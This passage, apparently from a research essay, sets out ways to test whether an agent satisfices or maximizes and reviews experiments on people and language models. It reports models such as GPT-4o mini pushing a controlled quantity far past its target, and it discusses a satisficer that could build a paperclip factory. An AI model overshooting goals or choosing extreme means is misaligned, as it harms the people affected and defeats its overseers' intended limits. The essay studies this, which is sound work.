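Unfortunately, a maximizer can switch in the same way. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, add the probability of reaching an aspiration level to an ordinary expected-utility calculation. They show that the result is equivalent to expected utility with a jump in the utility function. Suppose an agent values each point at 1 unit and gets 5 more units from reaching 95. It faces two choices:

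- **A certain 92, or an even chance of 89 or 95.** Both options average 92 points, but the gamble adds a 50 percent chance of the extra 5 units, which is worth 2.5. The agent takes the gamble.
- **A certain 96, or an even chance of 93 or 99.** Both options average 96 points, but the certain option secures all 5 extra units and the gamble only half of them on average. The agent plays it safe.

The capped maximizer is indifferent in the first choice and takes the safe option in the second, while the curved maximizer takes the safe option in both. Taking the first gamble is therefore evidence that an agent is neither of these. But it is not evidence for satisficing, and some satisficers would not take it. A satisficer that requires every possible outcome to reach 95 would find neither option in the first choice acceptable. The animals' behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, because an animal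 that maximizes its chance of surviving the night should also gamble when a reliable source would leave it short of food.

Alaoui and Penta show how choices between gambles can distinguish a jump in a utility function from a kink. They say an agent has "failure avoidance" if it will gamble to escape a failure even when the success on offer is barely above the threshold. It has "success attachment" if it will gamble for a success even when the failure it escapes is barely below the threshold. In both cases the agent gambles when failure is likely and becomes cautious when success is likely. An expected-utility maximizer can have both attitudes at the same threshold only if its utility function jumps there.

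Evidence for such jumps in people is mixed. Alaoui and Penta cite several experiments that support a jump at zero, the border between gains and losses. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven looked for such a jump in two experiments and did not find it (*No aspiration to win*, 2015). A tester therefore should not assume that an agent's target is zero or any other natural-looking number.

### Marathon runners and round numbers

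Running a marathon faster takes more effort, and many runners have a target time. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, analysed 9,524,071 finishing times, mostly from marathons held in the United States since 2000. They could not observe how much effort each runner was willing to make. They reasoned that ability and preparation vary smoothly across runners, so finishing times should too, unless the benefit of a faster time changes suddenly at some point.

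The same reasoning applies to the running example if the tester varies the cost per point and lets each agent choose where to stop. At costs of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 per point, the curved maximizer stops at 94, 95 and 96, while the capped maximizer and the threshold satisficer stop at 95 every time. Stopping at the same level across different costs therefore suggests a sudden change in value at that level, even if the tester never asks for a tradeoff rate.

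The runners' times clustered just below round numbers. At three hours, 51.4 percent more runners finished in the last minute before the mark than in the first minute after it. The difference was 29.6 percent at four hours and 21.7 percent at three and a half. Allen and colleagues also estimated how many people would have finished in the four minutes before each mark if the distribution had been smooth. The actual number was 24.6 percent higher than the estimate at three hours, and 47,363 runners higher at four hours.

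Part of the effect came from planning, since some bunching was already visible in the runners' pace at ten kilometres. Effort near the end also contributed. Most runners slow down over the last 2.195 kilometres, but those on course to finish close to four hours slowed by only 6 to 8 percent, compared with 8 to 11 percent for runners projected to finish well before or after four hours. Runners comfortably ahead of four hours may have eased off because their target was safe.

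A kink and a jump both produce this kind of bunching. In a simulation, Allen and colleagues reproduced it with a kink, where the benefit rises more steeply for runners who are still short of the target. A jump at the target gave a similar pattern, but it motivates only runners who can reach the target. A kink makes every minute more valuable to all who fall short, so even runners with no hope of reaching the target speed up. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how fast those slower runners would have gone without a target, which is easy in a simulation but not in real races. The researchers thought a combination was likely, and cited a study of runners' satisfaction with their times that found both a kink and a jump at the runners' goals.

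The model treats every runner as an optimizer who weighs the benefit of a faster time against its cost, so the bunching does not show that the runners were satisficing. It also does not show that most runners had a round-number target. In the simulation that best fitted the data, only 12 percent of runners around three hours and 6 percent around four hours cared about the round number, although these estimates depend on other assumptions in the model. A tester who pools the answers of many agents could likewise find a kink that only a few of them have.

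### Moving the pass mark

The simplest explanation for a kink may be that the task rewards reaching one level. Suppose a grader gives a reward worth 5 units for any score of at least 95 and nothing for a lower one. An agent that wants only this reward will accept costs of 0, 5, 0 and 5 units for the four steps in the first table, exactly like the threshold satisficer. Real incentives can have the same effect. Alaoui and Penta mention fund managers whose behaviour changes around a benchmark return, perhaps partly because their pay changes there.

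To test for this, the tester moves the pass mark to 97, tells the agent, and leaves everything else unchanged. An agent that wants only the payment now pays nothing for the step from 90 to 95 and up to 5 for the step from 95 to 97. An agent with its own fixed standard of 95 still pays up to 5 for the first step and nothing for the second. As a further check, the tester can remove the pass mark. The agent that wants only the payment should then refuse to pay for any improvement.

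The Boston Marathon provided a natural version of this test. Runners must qualify for it by finishing another marathon within a set time, which from 2003 to 2012 was 3 hours and 10 minutes for men aged 18 to 34. That could explain the bunching at 3:10. However, the organizers rounded times down, so a runner who finished in 3:10:59 still qualified. If qualification were the only motive, the bunching should have extended to 3:11. But Allen and colleagues found an excess of 6.2 percent in the minutes leading up to 3:10, and only 4.1 percent when they shifted the window one minute later. Qualification did seem to matter to some runners. When the researchers left out people whose qualifying time was a round number, the excess at 3:10 fell from 7.2 to 5.0 percent, the largest change at any of the marks. Three hours had not been a qualifying time since 1989, so the bunching there must have had another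 cause.

If the kink stays at 95 after the pass mark moves to 97, the current payoff is not the cause, though the agent could still be a maximizer whose own values change at 95. Training on tasks that always rewarded 95 might have given it such values. If the kink moves to 97, the agent may be maximizing the payment, or it may be a satisficer that has adopted the new pass mark as its aspiration level.

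People can change their targets quickly. Temperatures were close to 32°C during the 2007 Chicago Marathon, and only 3.2 percent of the runners in one survey met the goals they had set beforehand. Finishing times still bunched at 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00, which suggests that many runners switched to a slower round-number target during the race.

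## Testing whether the agent pays anything once the target is met

Steps above level 95 distinguish agents that want more from agents that do not. The tester can distinguish them more clearly by first bringing the agent to its target and then offering it something better at no cost.

### Free offers and token prices

The test has four steps:

1. Give the agent a result at level 95, and let it confirm the level.
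2. Offer it level 99 in exchange, free of charge.
3. Make the same offer at a token price, such as 0.1 units.
4. If the agent pays, raise the price until it refuses.

The kink test already gave the price at which each example agent stops. An agent may refuse a priced offer only because it dislikes cost, and making the offer free rules out that explanation. At a price of zero, a maximizer's answer depends only on whether it values level 99 more than level 95. If it does, even slightly, it has no reason to refuse.

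A tester who charges even a small price for further improvement can mistake a maximizer for a satisficer. The curved maximizer values the step from 99 to 100 at only 0.3 units, so it refuses to pay 0.5 for it, and 99 looks like its target. Offering the step for free avoids this mistake, because the maximizer then takes it.

A satisficer that has reached its target has no reason to accept or refuse a free improvement. The threshold satisficer refuses because its rule is to keep what it has, but another satisficer might take the extra points because they are on offer. The capped maximizer is also indifferent, since it values 95 and 99 equally. Under the convention that an indifferent agent pays, it would accept the free offer, unlike the threshold satisficer, but a real agent could break the tie either way. The token price removes the tie, so the threshold satisficer and the capped maximizer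 both refuse.

Refusing a free improvement is therefore evidence that an agent does not value it. Accepting a free improvement is only weak evidence that the agent wants more, but accepting even a small cost to get one is much stronger evidence, as long as the agent minds the cost at all.

### When a free offer has a hidden cost

A language model usually has to generate more tokens to produce a better answer, and someone has to read them. Another round of changes may also break a result that already works. *Scores Are Not Decisions* lists similar drawbacks of giving an agent more software tools than it needs, including delay, exposure of private data and a greater chance of errors.

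Suppose taking level 99 requires 3 units of effort that the tester has overlooked. The proportional maximizer still accepts, but the curved maximizer refuses, because the four extra points are worth only 2.2 units to it. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the curved maximizer has a target of 95. The tester can avoid this error by preparing both results in advance and asking the agent to name the one it wants. Naming either result takes the same effort, so the curved maximizer names 99.

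Suspicion is another hidden cost, and it may explain why some language models turned down free money in the discomfort experiment. As a control, the tester can also offer a free step from 90 to 95, which all four example agents accept. An agent that refuses this step too may distrust free offers or believe that no gain is left, so its refusal at 95 is not evidence of a target.

Agents can also continue past a target without valuing further success. *SimulCost* (2026) tests language models on choosing settings for physics simulations, where every attempt uses computing resources. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that in some runs the simulation converged early, meaning that it was already accurate enough, but the model kept looking for the "optimal solution", even though the instructions said that every attempt would add to the cost. The experts classed this as a misunderstanding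 of the instructions. They also criticized models for stopping as soon as the simulation converged, because they missed more efficient settings. A model that continued may therefore have been looking for a more efficient solution rather than a more accurate one. To interpret such behaviour, a tester needs a task in which only the success level can still improve.

### Maximizers with nothing left to gain

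On some tasks, getting more adds cost but no credit, so a maximizer will refuse it too, and refusal alone doesn't prove that an agent is a satisficer. For example, the payoff in *Scores Are Not Decisions* is the credit for having the required tools minus λ times the cost of the whole set. In its all-or-nothing version, a complete set earns a credit of 1 and an incomplete set earns 0. Suppose a task requires three tools, each tool costs 1 unit, and λ is 0.12. The three required tools give a payoff of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and adding a fourth lowers it to 0.52. A maximizer that knows which tools the task requires will refuse the fourth at any positive cost, as a satisficer would, and will be indifferent if the tool is free.

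The paper also considers a payoff with partial credit, equal to the share of the required tools that the set contains. Extra tools are worthless under this version too, so the two payoffs differ only below the target. With partial credit, each of the three required tools adds a third of a unit of value, much as each point below 95 adds value for the capped maximizer. Without it, a set with two of the required tools is worth no more than a set with none. We therefore cannot tell from offers above the target which of these payoffs an agent is maximizing.

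Some real tasks are nearly all-or-nothing. In the paper's simulated retail tasks, a customer-service agent with exactly the required tools succeeded 67 percent of the time. Removing one required tool cut this to 24 percent. With all seven available information-reading tools, the agent succeeded 58 percent of the time, so the extra tools brought no visible benefit. An agent that declined the extra tools could easily have been maximizing its success.

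The tester can rule out this explanation much as in the pass-mark test, by rewarding every point up to 100 and telling the agent so. An agent that still refuses free points above 95 may be a satisficer or a capped maximizer.

### More output and more certainty

A maximizer that would incur no cost for further output may still incur one to be more certain that it has reached its target. The tool-selection rule in *Scores Are Not Decisions* applies when the required tools are unknown. Under the all-or-nothing payoff, the value of adding one more tool and then stopping is the probability that this tool is the only one still missing. The tool is worth adding if that probability, divided by the tool's cost, is at least λ. With a cost of 1 and λ at 0.12, a 12 percent chance is enough, so the rule will often add tools that turn out to be unnecessary. An observer who knows what the task requires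 may mistake this for a desire for more than enough, when the agent is adding tools to be more certain that it has enough.

The level of certainty at which such a maximizer stops is not a standard either, because it depends on how the remaining risk is divided among the tools. Suppose two sets of tools each have an 80 percent chance of being complete. In the first case, the remaining 20 percent is the chance that one particular tool is missing, so the maximizer buys that tool and reaches 100 percent. In the second, any one of four tools might be missing, with a 5 percent chance for each. No single tool is worth its cost, and buying all four would cost 0.48 for a gain of 0.20, so the maximizer stops at 80 percent. Someone who mistook these stopping points for aspiration levels would wrongly conclude that the agent's level had changed, when it followed the same rule in both cases.

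The same issue arises in the running example if the agent cannot be sure of its score. Consider an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching 95 and values success at 100 units. A check that raises that chance from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth 100 × 0.009 = 0.9 units to it. A second check, which raises the chance to 99.99 percent, is worth 0.09 units, and a third is worth 0.009. If each check costs 0.05 units, the agent makes the first two and skips the third. If checks are free, it has no reason to stop checking, like the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's red-car example.

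The tester should therefore offer more output and more certainty separately. The first offer replaces a confirmed 95 with a confirmed 99. The second is a check that raises the chance of having at least 95. The table shows the highest price that several agents would accept for each offer, assuming that any result below 95 is 90.

| Agent | Confirmed 95 to confirmed 99 | Chance of at least 95 raised from 99% to 99.9% |
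|---|---|---|
| Proportional maximizer | 4 | 0.045 |
| Capped maximizer | 0 | 0.045 |
| Maximizer of the chance of reaching 95 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Satisficer content with a 99% chance | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficer that requires a 99.9% chance and accepts costs up to 5 | 0 | 5 |

The second column distinguishes agents that look the same in the first. The capped maximizer will pay for certainty, but so little that it would refuse even a token price of 0.1. The tester therefore needs to offer a free check or set a much lower price. Paying for certainty is not always a sign of maximizing. The satisficer in the last row, which has a strict standard for risk, pays more than any other agent, but would then pay nothing to go from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

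### Choosing among several acceptable options

The tester can show the agent several results at once instead of offering improvements one by one, then repeat the choice many times and see whether the agent always picks the same result. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) adds to Simon's satisficer the assumptions that it examines the options in a random order and takes the best one available if none meets its standard. Its choices can therefore vary only when at least two options meet the standard.

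The table applies this to free results at different success levels.

| Results on offer | Satisficer with a standard of 95 | Proportional or curved maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and 92 | Always 92 | Always 92 |
| 92 and 96 | Always 96 | Always 96 |
| 96 and 99 | Sometimes 96, sometimes 99 | Always 99 |
| 92, 96 and 99 | Sometimes 96, sometimes 99, never 92 | Always 99 |

A careless maximizer might also sometimes take 96 instead of 99, but it would probably sometimes take 90 instead of 92 as well. Aguiar and colleagues' model excludes an agent that sometimes takes 90 and sometimes 92, yet always takes 96 when it is on offer. If the agent takes both 90 and 92, both must meet its standard, so it should sometimes take 92 when 96 is also available.

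The argument depends on a condition that Aguiar and colleagues call full support, which requires every option to have some chance of being the first one the agent examines. They also assume that the agent is never exactly indifferent between two options. They prove that without any restriction on the search order, satisficing is compatible with every possible pattern of choices. For example, a satisficer that always looked at the highest number first would choose 99 every time, just as a maximizer would. Shuffling the list may not prevent this, because the tester cannot be sure that the agent reads it from the top.

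The menus also need to include some low options between which the agent chooses consistently. Otherwise, an agent that sometimes picks every option from every menu fits the model too, as a satisficer whose standard is below everything on offer. To identify the standard reliably, Aguiar and colleagues need the agent's choices from every pair and every group of three, which means ten menus for the four levels in the table. The choice frequencies reflect how often the agent comes across each acceptable option first, so taking 96 in five trials out of eight doesn't show how much it likes 96.

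Even a perfect match does not prove that the agent is satisficing. Aguiar and colleagues point out that a maximizer makes the same choices if it examines everything, is indifferent only among its best options, and breaks those ties at random. The capped maximizer can behave this way, since it ranks 92 above 90 but is indifferent between 96 and 99.

A small cost can break the tie. If 96 is free and 99 costs 0.1 units, the capped maximizer always takes 96, provided that reading the whole menu costs it almost nothing. The proportional and curved maximizers still take 99. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option still varies between the two, because both meet its standards for success and cost. A satisficer that looks for the cheapest acceptable option would always take 96, as the capped maximizer does.

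### What a satisficer does above its threshold

A satisficer's indifference among acceptable options can have larger consequences than a choice between 96 and 99. Armstrong, whose LessWrong post argued that satisficers want to become maximizers, has also pointed out that a satisficer's behaviour above its threshold is undefined. Suppose an agent must obtain at least 95 paperclips, and can either buy a box of 100 or build a factory that makes millions. Both options meet the standard, so a satisficer has no reason, by definition, to prefer the box. A limit on cost excludes the factory only if the agent counts the factory's costs, including those that fall on other people.

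A single extreme result therefore does not rule out a satisficer. It would rule out the threshold satisficer, but only because that agent also has a rule to keep what it has. Free offers can show whether an agent has such a rule. Anyone who hopes that satisficing will prevent extreme outcomes needs to know this as well as the agent's aspiration level.

### Language models that overshoot their targets

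Agents may also overshoot a target even when doing so makes things worse for them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025, revised 2026) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple long-running tasks. In the first, the model had to keep a quantity in a simulated body close to a target of 100. Random changes pushed the quantity up or down at every step, and the model chose how much to consume in response. Straying too far in either direction reduced its reward. The second task had two such quantities, independent of each other. In the third, the model gathered two resources, each of which brought a smaller reward the more of it the model already had. In the fourth, the model harvested a food supply that regrew more slowly as the model depleted it. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per run.

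Both models usually managed a single quantity well. With two quantities, they sometimes pushed one far beyond its target, often after a period of correct behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. With a few interruptions, its consumption kept rising like this, reaching 325 units at step 99. The second quantity ended 10,978 above its target, while the first stayed within about 10 units of its target in the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print. In another run, the model controlled both quantities for about forty steps before losing control of one, which finished 227 above target.

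The models also neglected one of the two resources in the gathering task. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gathered only the first resource from step 11 onwards, taking the maximum of ten units per step, and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. A hint that balance was beneficial helped but did not prevent all such failures. In the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini took too little.

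Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not give the share of runs that overshot. They print selected examples and leave readers to compute totals from the raw logs. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta defend this choice in the discussion under their LessWrong post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. They argue that averages hide the pattern because failures start at different steps and affect different quantities, and successful runs dilute them. These are good reasons not to average the trajectories, but the failed runs can still be counted. The descriptions of frequency also vary. The post describes frequent failures with two quantities, whereas Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, writes that models "occasionally flip" and lists measuring the rate as future work. With ten runs per task, even an exact count would give only an imprecise estimate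 of the true rate. If five of the ten had overshot, the 95 percent interval would run from about 19 to 81 percent.

The models overshot as if they were maximizing a quantity, but they were not maximizing their reward, which fell as they moved further from the target. Both a satisficer and a competent maximizer of that reward would have stopped. The prompts complicate the comparison because they included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", which a test for satisficing should leave out.

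Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. A model may default to treating more as always better. It may add the two objectives together, which would make ten units of one resource as good as five of each. Or it may copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. Copying fits the run in which consumption grew by 5 units at a time, since the model could have been continuing a series of numbers. In the revised version, Pihlakas and Kuriakose present their results as evidence about behaviour, not its mechanism. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation but does not settle why the failures appear only with more than one objective.

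Readers of the LessWrong post questioned the wording more than the results. The post originally called the models "utility monsters", and one commenter objected that this term normally means a being that gets far more utility from each unit of a resource than anyone else does. Pihlakas changed the label to "runaway optimiser". That label may also overstate what the models do, since a model that copies its last few actions is not optimizing anything.

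Both models are now old, and newer ones may not fail in the same way, but the results are a reason to offer each free or nearly free improvement in a new conversation. A model that has accepted four improvements in a row may accept a fifth just to continue the pattern. But separate conversations don't show how the model behaves over a long task. GPT-4o mini looked well controlled for the first forty steps of one run, so testing whether an agent will stay at its target also requires runs that continue long after it gets there.

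## Testing whether accepted costs rise with the stakes

A tester cannot use offers above level 95 to distinguish the capped maximizer from the threshold satisficer, but the two have different reasons for accepting a cost of at most 5 units to go from 90 to 95. The capped maximizer stops at 5 because that is what the five points are worth to it, so it should accept a higher cost if they become worth more. The threshold satisficer's limit of 5 is a fixed part of its rule. The tester can therefore raise the stakes, meaning how much success is worth, and see whether the highest accepted cost also rises.

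### The procedure

1. Find the highest price at which the agent accepts the step from 90 to 95.
2. Multiply the worth of success by a known factor, such as ten. Leave the task, the agent's budget and the badness of each unit of cost as they were.
3. Find the highest accepted price again.
4. Repeat with several other factors, then return to the original stakes to check that the first answer still holds.

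A tester can multiply the worth of success by using the same result for ten identical jobs instead of one. A bonus for each extra point would be a poor substitute because it changes the shape of the maximizer's values as well as their size. If the tester gave 9 units per point all the way to 100, the capped maximizer would start spending resources on points above 95.

If the stakes and the badness of each unit of cost both rise tenfold, the test can't distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer. The ratio that sets the maximizer's limit doesn't change, so both stay at 5.

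A tester can easily scale the value of both tasks by accident. The earlier agent has 10 units of computing time to divide between this task and another. If only this task becomes ten times as valuable, the agent will give up all 10 units for the five points. If both tasks become ten times as valuable, the success it loses on the other task is also worth ten times as much, so it will still give up at most 5 units.

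Some experiments deliberately scale the value of success and the cost together. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers language models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, both stated in a made-up currency of tokens. It then tells the model that its final tokens will determine something of consequence, such as extra GPU cores, or money at $10 a token. This is a sensible way to test whether attitudes to risk change when the tokens matter. A test of whether accepted costs rise with the stakes would have to attach the consequence to success alone and measure the cost in something other than tokens.

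Language models may also react to the numbers themselves. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They multiplied every penalty by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which should not affect a player that cares only about the penalties. But Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 percent of its choices at one scale and 91 percent at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged only from 37 to 45 percent. The largest shifts were mostly at the low end, where the penalties included fractions. A tester should therefore avoid fractions and check that the agent gives the same answer when the offer is in cents instead of dollars.

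### How fast a maximizer's limit should rise

The elasticity of the accepted cost is the percentage by which it changes when the stakes change by 1 percent. Let *S* be the factor that multiplies the stakes, *G* the value of the improvement at ordinary stakes, and *c\** the highest cost the agent accepts. The elasticity is

ε = (dc\*/dS) · (S/c\*)

With only two measurements, the tester can use ln(c₂/c₁) / ln(S₂/S₁), which gives the average elasticity between them. A maximizer's limit is the cost at which k(c\*) = SG, so the elasticity depends on how the disvalue *k* grows:

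- If every unit of cost is equally bad, k(c) = λc and c\* = SG/λ. The limit is proportional to the stakes, and the elasticity is 1.
- If the disvalue grows with the square of the cost, k(c) = ac² and c\* = √(SG/a). The elasticity is 0.5, so tenfold stakes multiply the limit by √10, or about 3.2.
- If the agent has a fixed cost limit, c\* does not depend on *S*, and the elasticity is 0.

More generally, if disvalue grows with the *n*th power of the cost, the elasticity is 1/*n*. A maximizer can therefore have an elasticity close to 0, but only if its dislike of cost rises very steeply. For an elasticity of 0.1, disvalue would have to grow with the tenth power of the cost, so doubling the cost would make it 1,024 times as bad.

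The elasticity can also exceed 1 if each further unit of cost matters less than the last. This is true of the logarithmic price responses that Kireyev found in about half of the price-sensitive models on PriceBench, the hotel-booking benchmark. Suppose two agents, one with a linear response to price and one with a logarithmic response, would each pay $50 on top of a $250 room for some improvement. If the improvement becomes ten times as valuable, the linear agent will pay $500 extra. The logarithmic agent was willing to pay 1.2 times the original price and will now pay 1.2^10 times that price, which is about $1,300 extra, an elasticity of 1.4.

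These figures are predictions from the shape of the curves, because PriceBench varied prices and hotel features but not the stakes. The models that hardly reacted to price below about $200 could give a misleading result. If their aversion to higher prices rises steeply enough above that point, the most they would pay could stay near $200 over a wide range of stakes, as though they had a fixed standard for cost.

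### Tenfold stakes for the example agents

The table gives the highest cost each agent accepts for the step from 90 to 95. It also includes two maximizers from earlier sections. One gets all its value from reaching level 95, which is worth 5 units to it. The other values every point at 1 unit and counts a cost *c* as a loss of c²/5 units.

| Agent | Ordinary stakes | Tenfold stakes | Elasticity |
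|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional maximizer | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Curved maximizer | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Capped maximizer | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Maximizer with a jump at 95 | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Maximizer with squared costs | 5 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Threshold satisficer | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The capped maximizer now values each point below 95 at 10 units, so it accepts a cost of 50 units for five of them. It still accepts no cost for points above 95. The maximizer with a jump matters more, because it matched the threshold satisficer on every offer in the kink test. In this test, it accepts ten times the cost that the satisficer accepts.

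If the tester already knows that an agent's limit at ordinary stakes is 5, one more offer may be enough to tell a maximizer from a threshold satisficer. At ten times the stakes and a price of 10, every maximizer in the table accepts and the threshold satisficer refuses.

### Maximizers that hardly respond

A prize ten times larger is not always worth ten times as much. Suppose the value of a prize *M* grows as M^ρ, with ρ below 1, while costs are linear. The accepted cost then also grows as M^ρ, so its elasticity with respect to prize size is ρ. An elasticity of 0.5 could therefore come from the diminishing value of additional money or from a growing dislike of cost.

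This flattening may be extreme in language models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. Estimates of ρ for the nine post-trained models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. With linear costs, a maximizer with exponents in this range would raise its limit from 5 to only between 5.1 and 11.7 when the prize grew tenfold. The models rated feelings rather than making choices, so the exponents may not carry over to what a model will pay. The ratings flattened for losses as well as gains, which suggests a partial remedy. If the agent pays its costs in the same currency as the prize, and both flatten with the same exponent, the two effects cancel and the elasticity returns to 1.

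If value has an upper limit, the response to higher stakes can be even smaller. Environmental economists survey people about what they would pay for a cleaner lake or a protected forest, and often check whether they offer more for a larger benefit. Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, showed that when people have bounded utility functions, their offers can increase by an arbitrarily small amount as the benefit grows. A weak response is therefore compatible with ordinary maximizing.

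A weak response to higher stakes can also have more mundane causes. In a survey about oil spills in Arctic Norway, people would pay 1,869 kroner to avoid a very large spill and 1,086 kroner to avoid a small one. This was the only statistically significant difference among the four spill sizes. According to *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, the response to size improved after the analysis allowed for several confounding factors, including how likely people thought the benefit was to materialize. An agent that doubts the tester's promise of tenfold stakes will likewise respond too little.

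A tester can avoid the problem of flattening value by changing the chance that the result counts instead of the size of the prize. Suppose the agent always bears the cost, but the tester uses its result only 10 percent of the time. An expected-utility maximizer then values the improvement at exactly a tenth of its value when the result is certain to count, whatever the shape of the agent's value function. With linear costs, the agent's limit is 0.5 at 10 percent and 5 at certainty. This method assumes that the agent treats probabilities correctly. With the human-like decision weights described earlier, moving from 10 percent to certainty multiplies the value by about 5.4 rather than 10, so the elasticity is 0.73.

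The agent also needs enough to spend. A proportional maximizer with a budget of 20 units can spend only 20 when the stakes rise tenfold, so an observer would calculate an elasticity of 0.6 instead of 1.

### Satisficers that respond

A satisficer can scale its cost limit to the task, for example by spending at most 5 percent of what a job is worth. It then accepts costs up to 5 on a job worth 100 units and up to 50 on a job worth 1,000, so its elasticity is 1. Repeating the step from 90 to 92 at tenfold stakes would distinguish it from the capped maximizer, which accepts a cost of 20 while the satisficer accepts none. But the maximizer with a jump at 95 also accepts none, so accepted costs alone cannot distinguish that agent from this satisficer.

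Higher stakes can also lead a satisficer to raise its aspiration level. If the level rises from 95 to 99, the satisficer will not accept any cost to reach 95, because 95 no longer counts as success. To a tester who looks only at the step to 95, the agent would seem to care less about success as the stakes rise. The tester should therefore include steps to higher levels each time the stakes change.

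Instructions may change a language model's rule altogether. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced ABxLab, a testbed in which an agent compares two products on a shopping website and puts one in its basket. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. When two products had the same rating, being cheaper made a product up to 93 percentage points more likely to be chosen, with the largest effect in Llama 4 Maverick. In a further experiment with six models, the prompt described the user as "on a tight budget" or as willing to pay more for a better product, without naming a sum. The stated preference then dominated the choice, and other considerations largely lost their influence. Cherep and colleagues write on their project page that such preferences act "almost like hard rules".

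These experiments varied prices, ratings, persuasive messages and the user's attitude to price, but not the stakes. The agents also had to choose one of the two products, so the results don't show the highest price they would accept, which is needed to calculate an elasticity. The results do suggest that a sentence such as "this task is extremely important" could switch a model from one rule to another. Measuring at several levels of stakes would help reveal such a switch. On a log-log plot, constant elasticity gives a straight line, whereas a switch gives one jump with little change on either side.

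The amount of text may matter as well as its meaning. When Reusens and colleagues lengthened the description of a harbour view, Gemini 3.1 Pro's willingness to pay for the view almost doubled, and the figures for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B more than quadrupled. In PriceBench, the price Phi-4 Mini put on one extra point of review score fell from $1,020 to $147 when it was asked to reason before answering. The prompts for low and high stakes should therefore be identical except for the number that sets the stakes.

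### Experiments that varied stakes or prices

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) varied the stakes in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. A proposer who offers more therefore gives up money for a better chance of success. Six models played with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, 50 times in each setting. The table gives the share that each model offered as proposer, according to Araujo and Uhlig's linear fits, and the implied elasticity of the dollar amount offered.

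| Model | Share of $10 offered | Share of $10,000 offered | Elasticity of dollars offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 41% | 25% | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 32% | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 8% | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 44% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 29% | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 54% | 0.96 |

The elasticities are all close to 1, as they would be for a maximizer with linear costs. But the amount responders required also grew with the sum. A responder who insists on 30 percent wants $3 in the smallest game and $3,000 in the largest. A proposer would offer such responders a constant share whether it maximized its expected payoff or followed a simple rule such as "offer 40 percent". The results rule out a fixed limit in dollars, but they cannot distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer whose limit is a percentage.

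The model's role also affected its offers more than the stakes did. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 72 percentage points less when advising a human proposer than when playing for itself. In the same analysis, making the sum a thousand times larger lowered its offer by only 18 points.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, varied prices and rewards but not stakes. Three Claude models explored four virtual rooms containing letters. One room held letters on topics that the model had said it liked, two held coding problems and repetitive tasks, and one held criticism of the model. In one condition, the model started with 200 coins and paid 20 to enter its favourite room or 2 to enter the criticism room. In another, it earned 2 coins in the favourite room and 20 in the criticism room. The table gives the average number of letters read per session in these two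 rooms, with the favourite room first.

| Model | No coins | Favourite costs ten times as much | Criticism pays ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |

The third model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had no clear favourite when coins were not involved and read mostly criticism when that paid best. Opus 4 kept preferring its favourite room at ten times the price, which could mean either that it valued the letters highly or that it did not mind spending coins. Tagliabue and Dung point out that they never told the models what the coins were for or how many would count as a lot. The models also paid to enter a room rather than to read each letter, so one entry fee could cover all 20 letters. Because the value of the letters never changed, the experiment cannot show whether a model's limit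 would rise with the stakes.

The offers of money for discomfort described earlier come closer, because Cedro and colleagues varied the payment while holding the discomfort fixed. For Llama 3.3 70B, raising the payment by a few percent made the accepted wait five times longer. This elasticity is far above 1, which is expected if the disvalue of waiting levels off as the wait grows, and is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on waiting time.

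Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, varied how much success was worth while keeping the task the same, but they measured the quality of the work rather than what a model would give up to succeed. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, and ranked the outcomes for each model. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations as competition entries. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Panels of language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise.

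Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than no stated outcome. The models could have done better, since entries written with an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of the time. The appeal also added about 66 words to an incident report, a rough measure of the extra tokens used, while a preferred outcome added fewer than 2.

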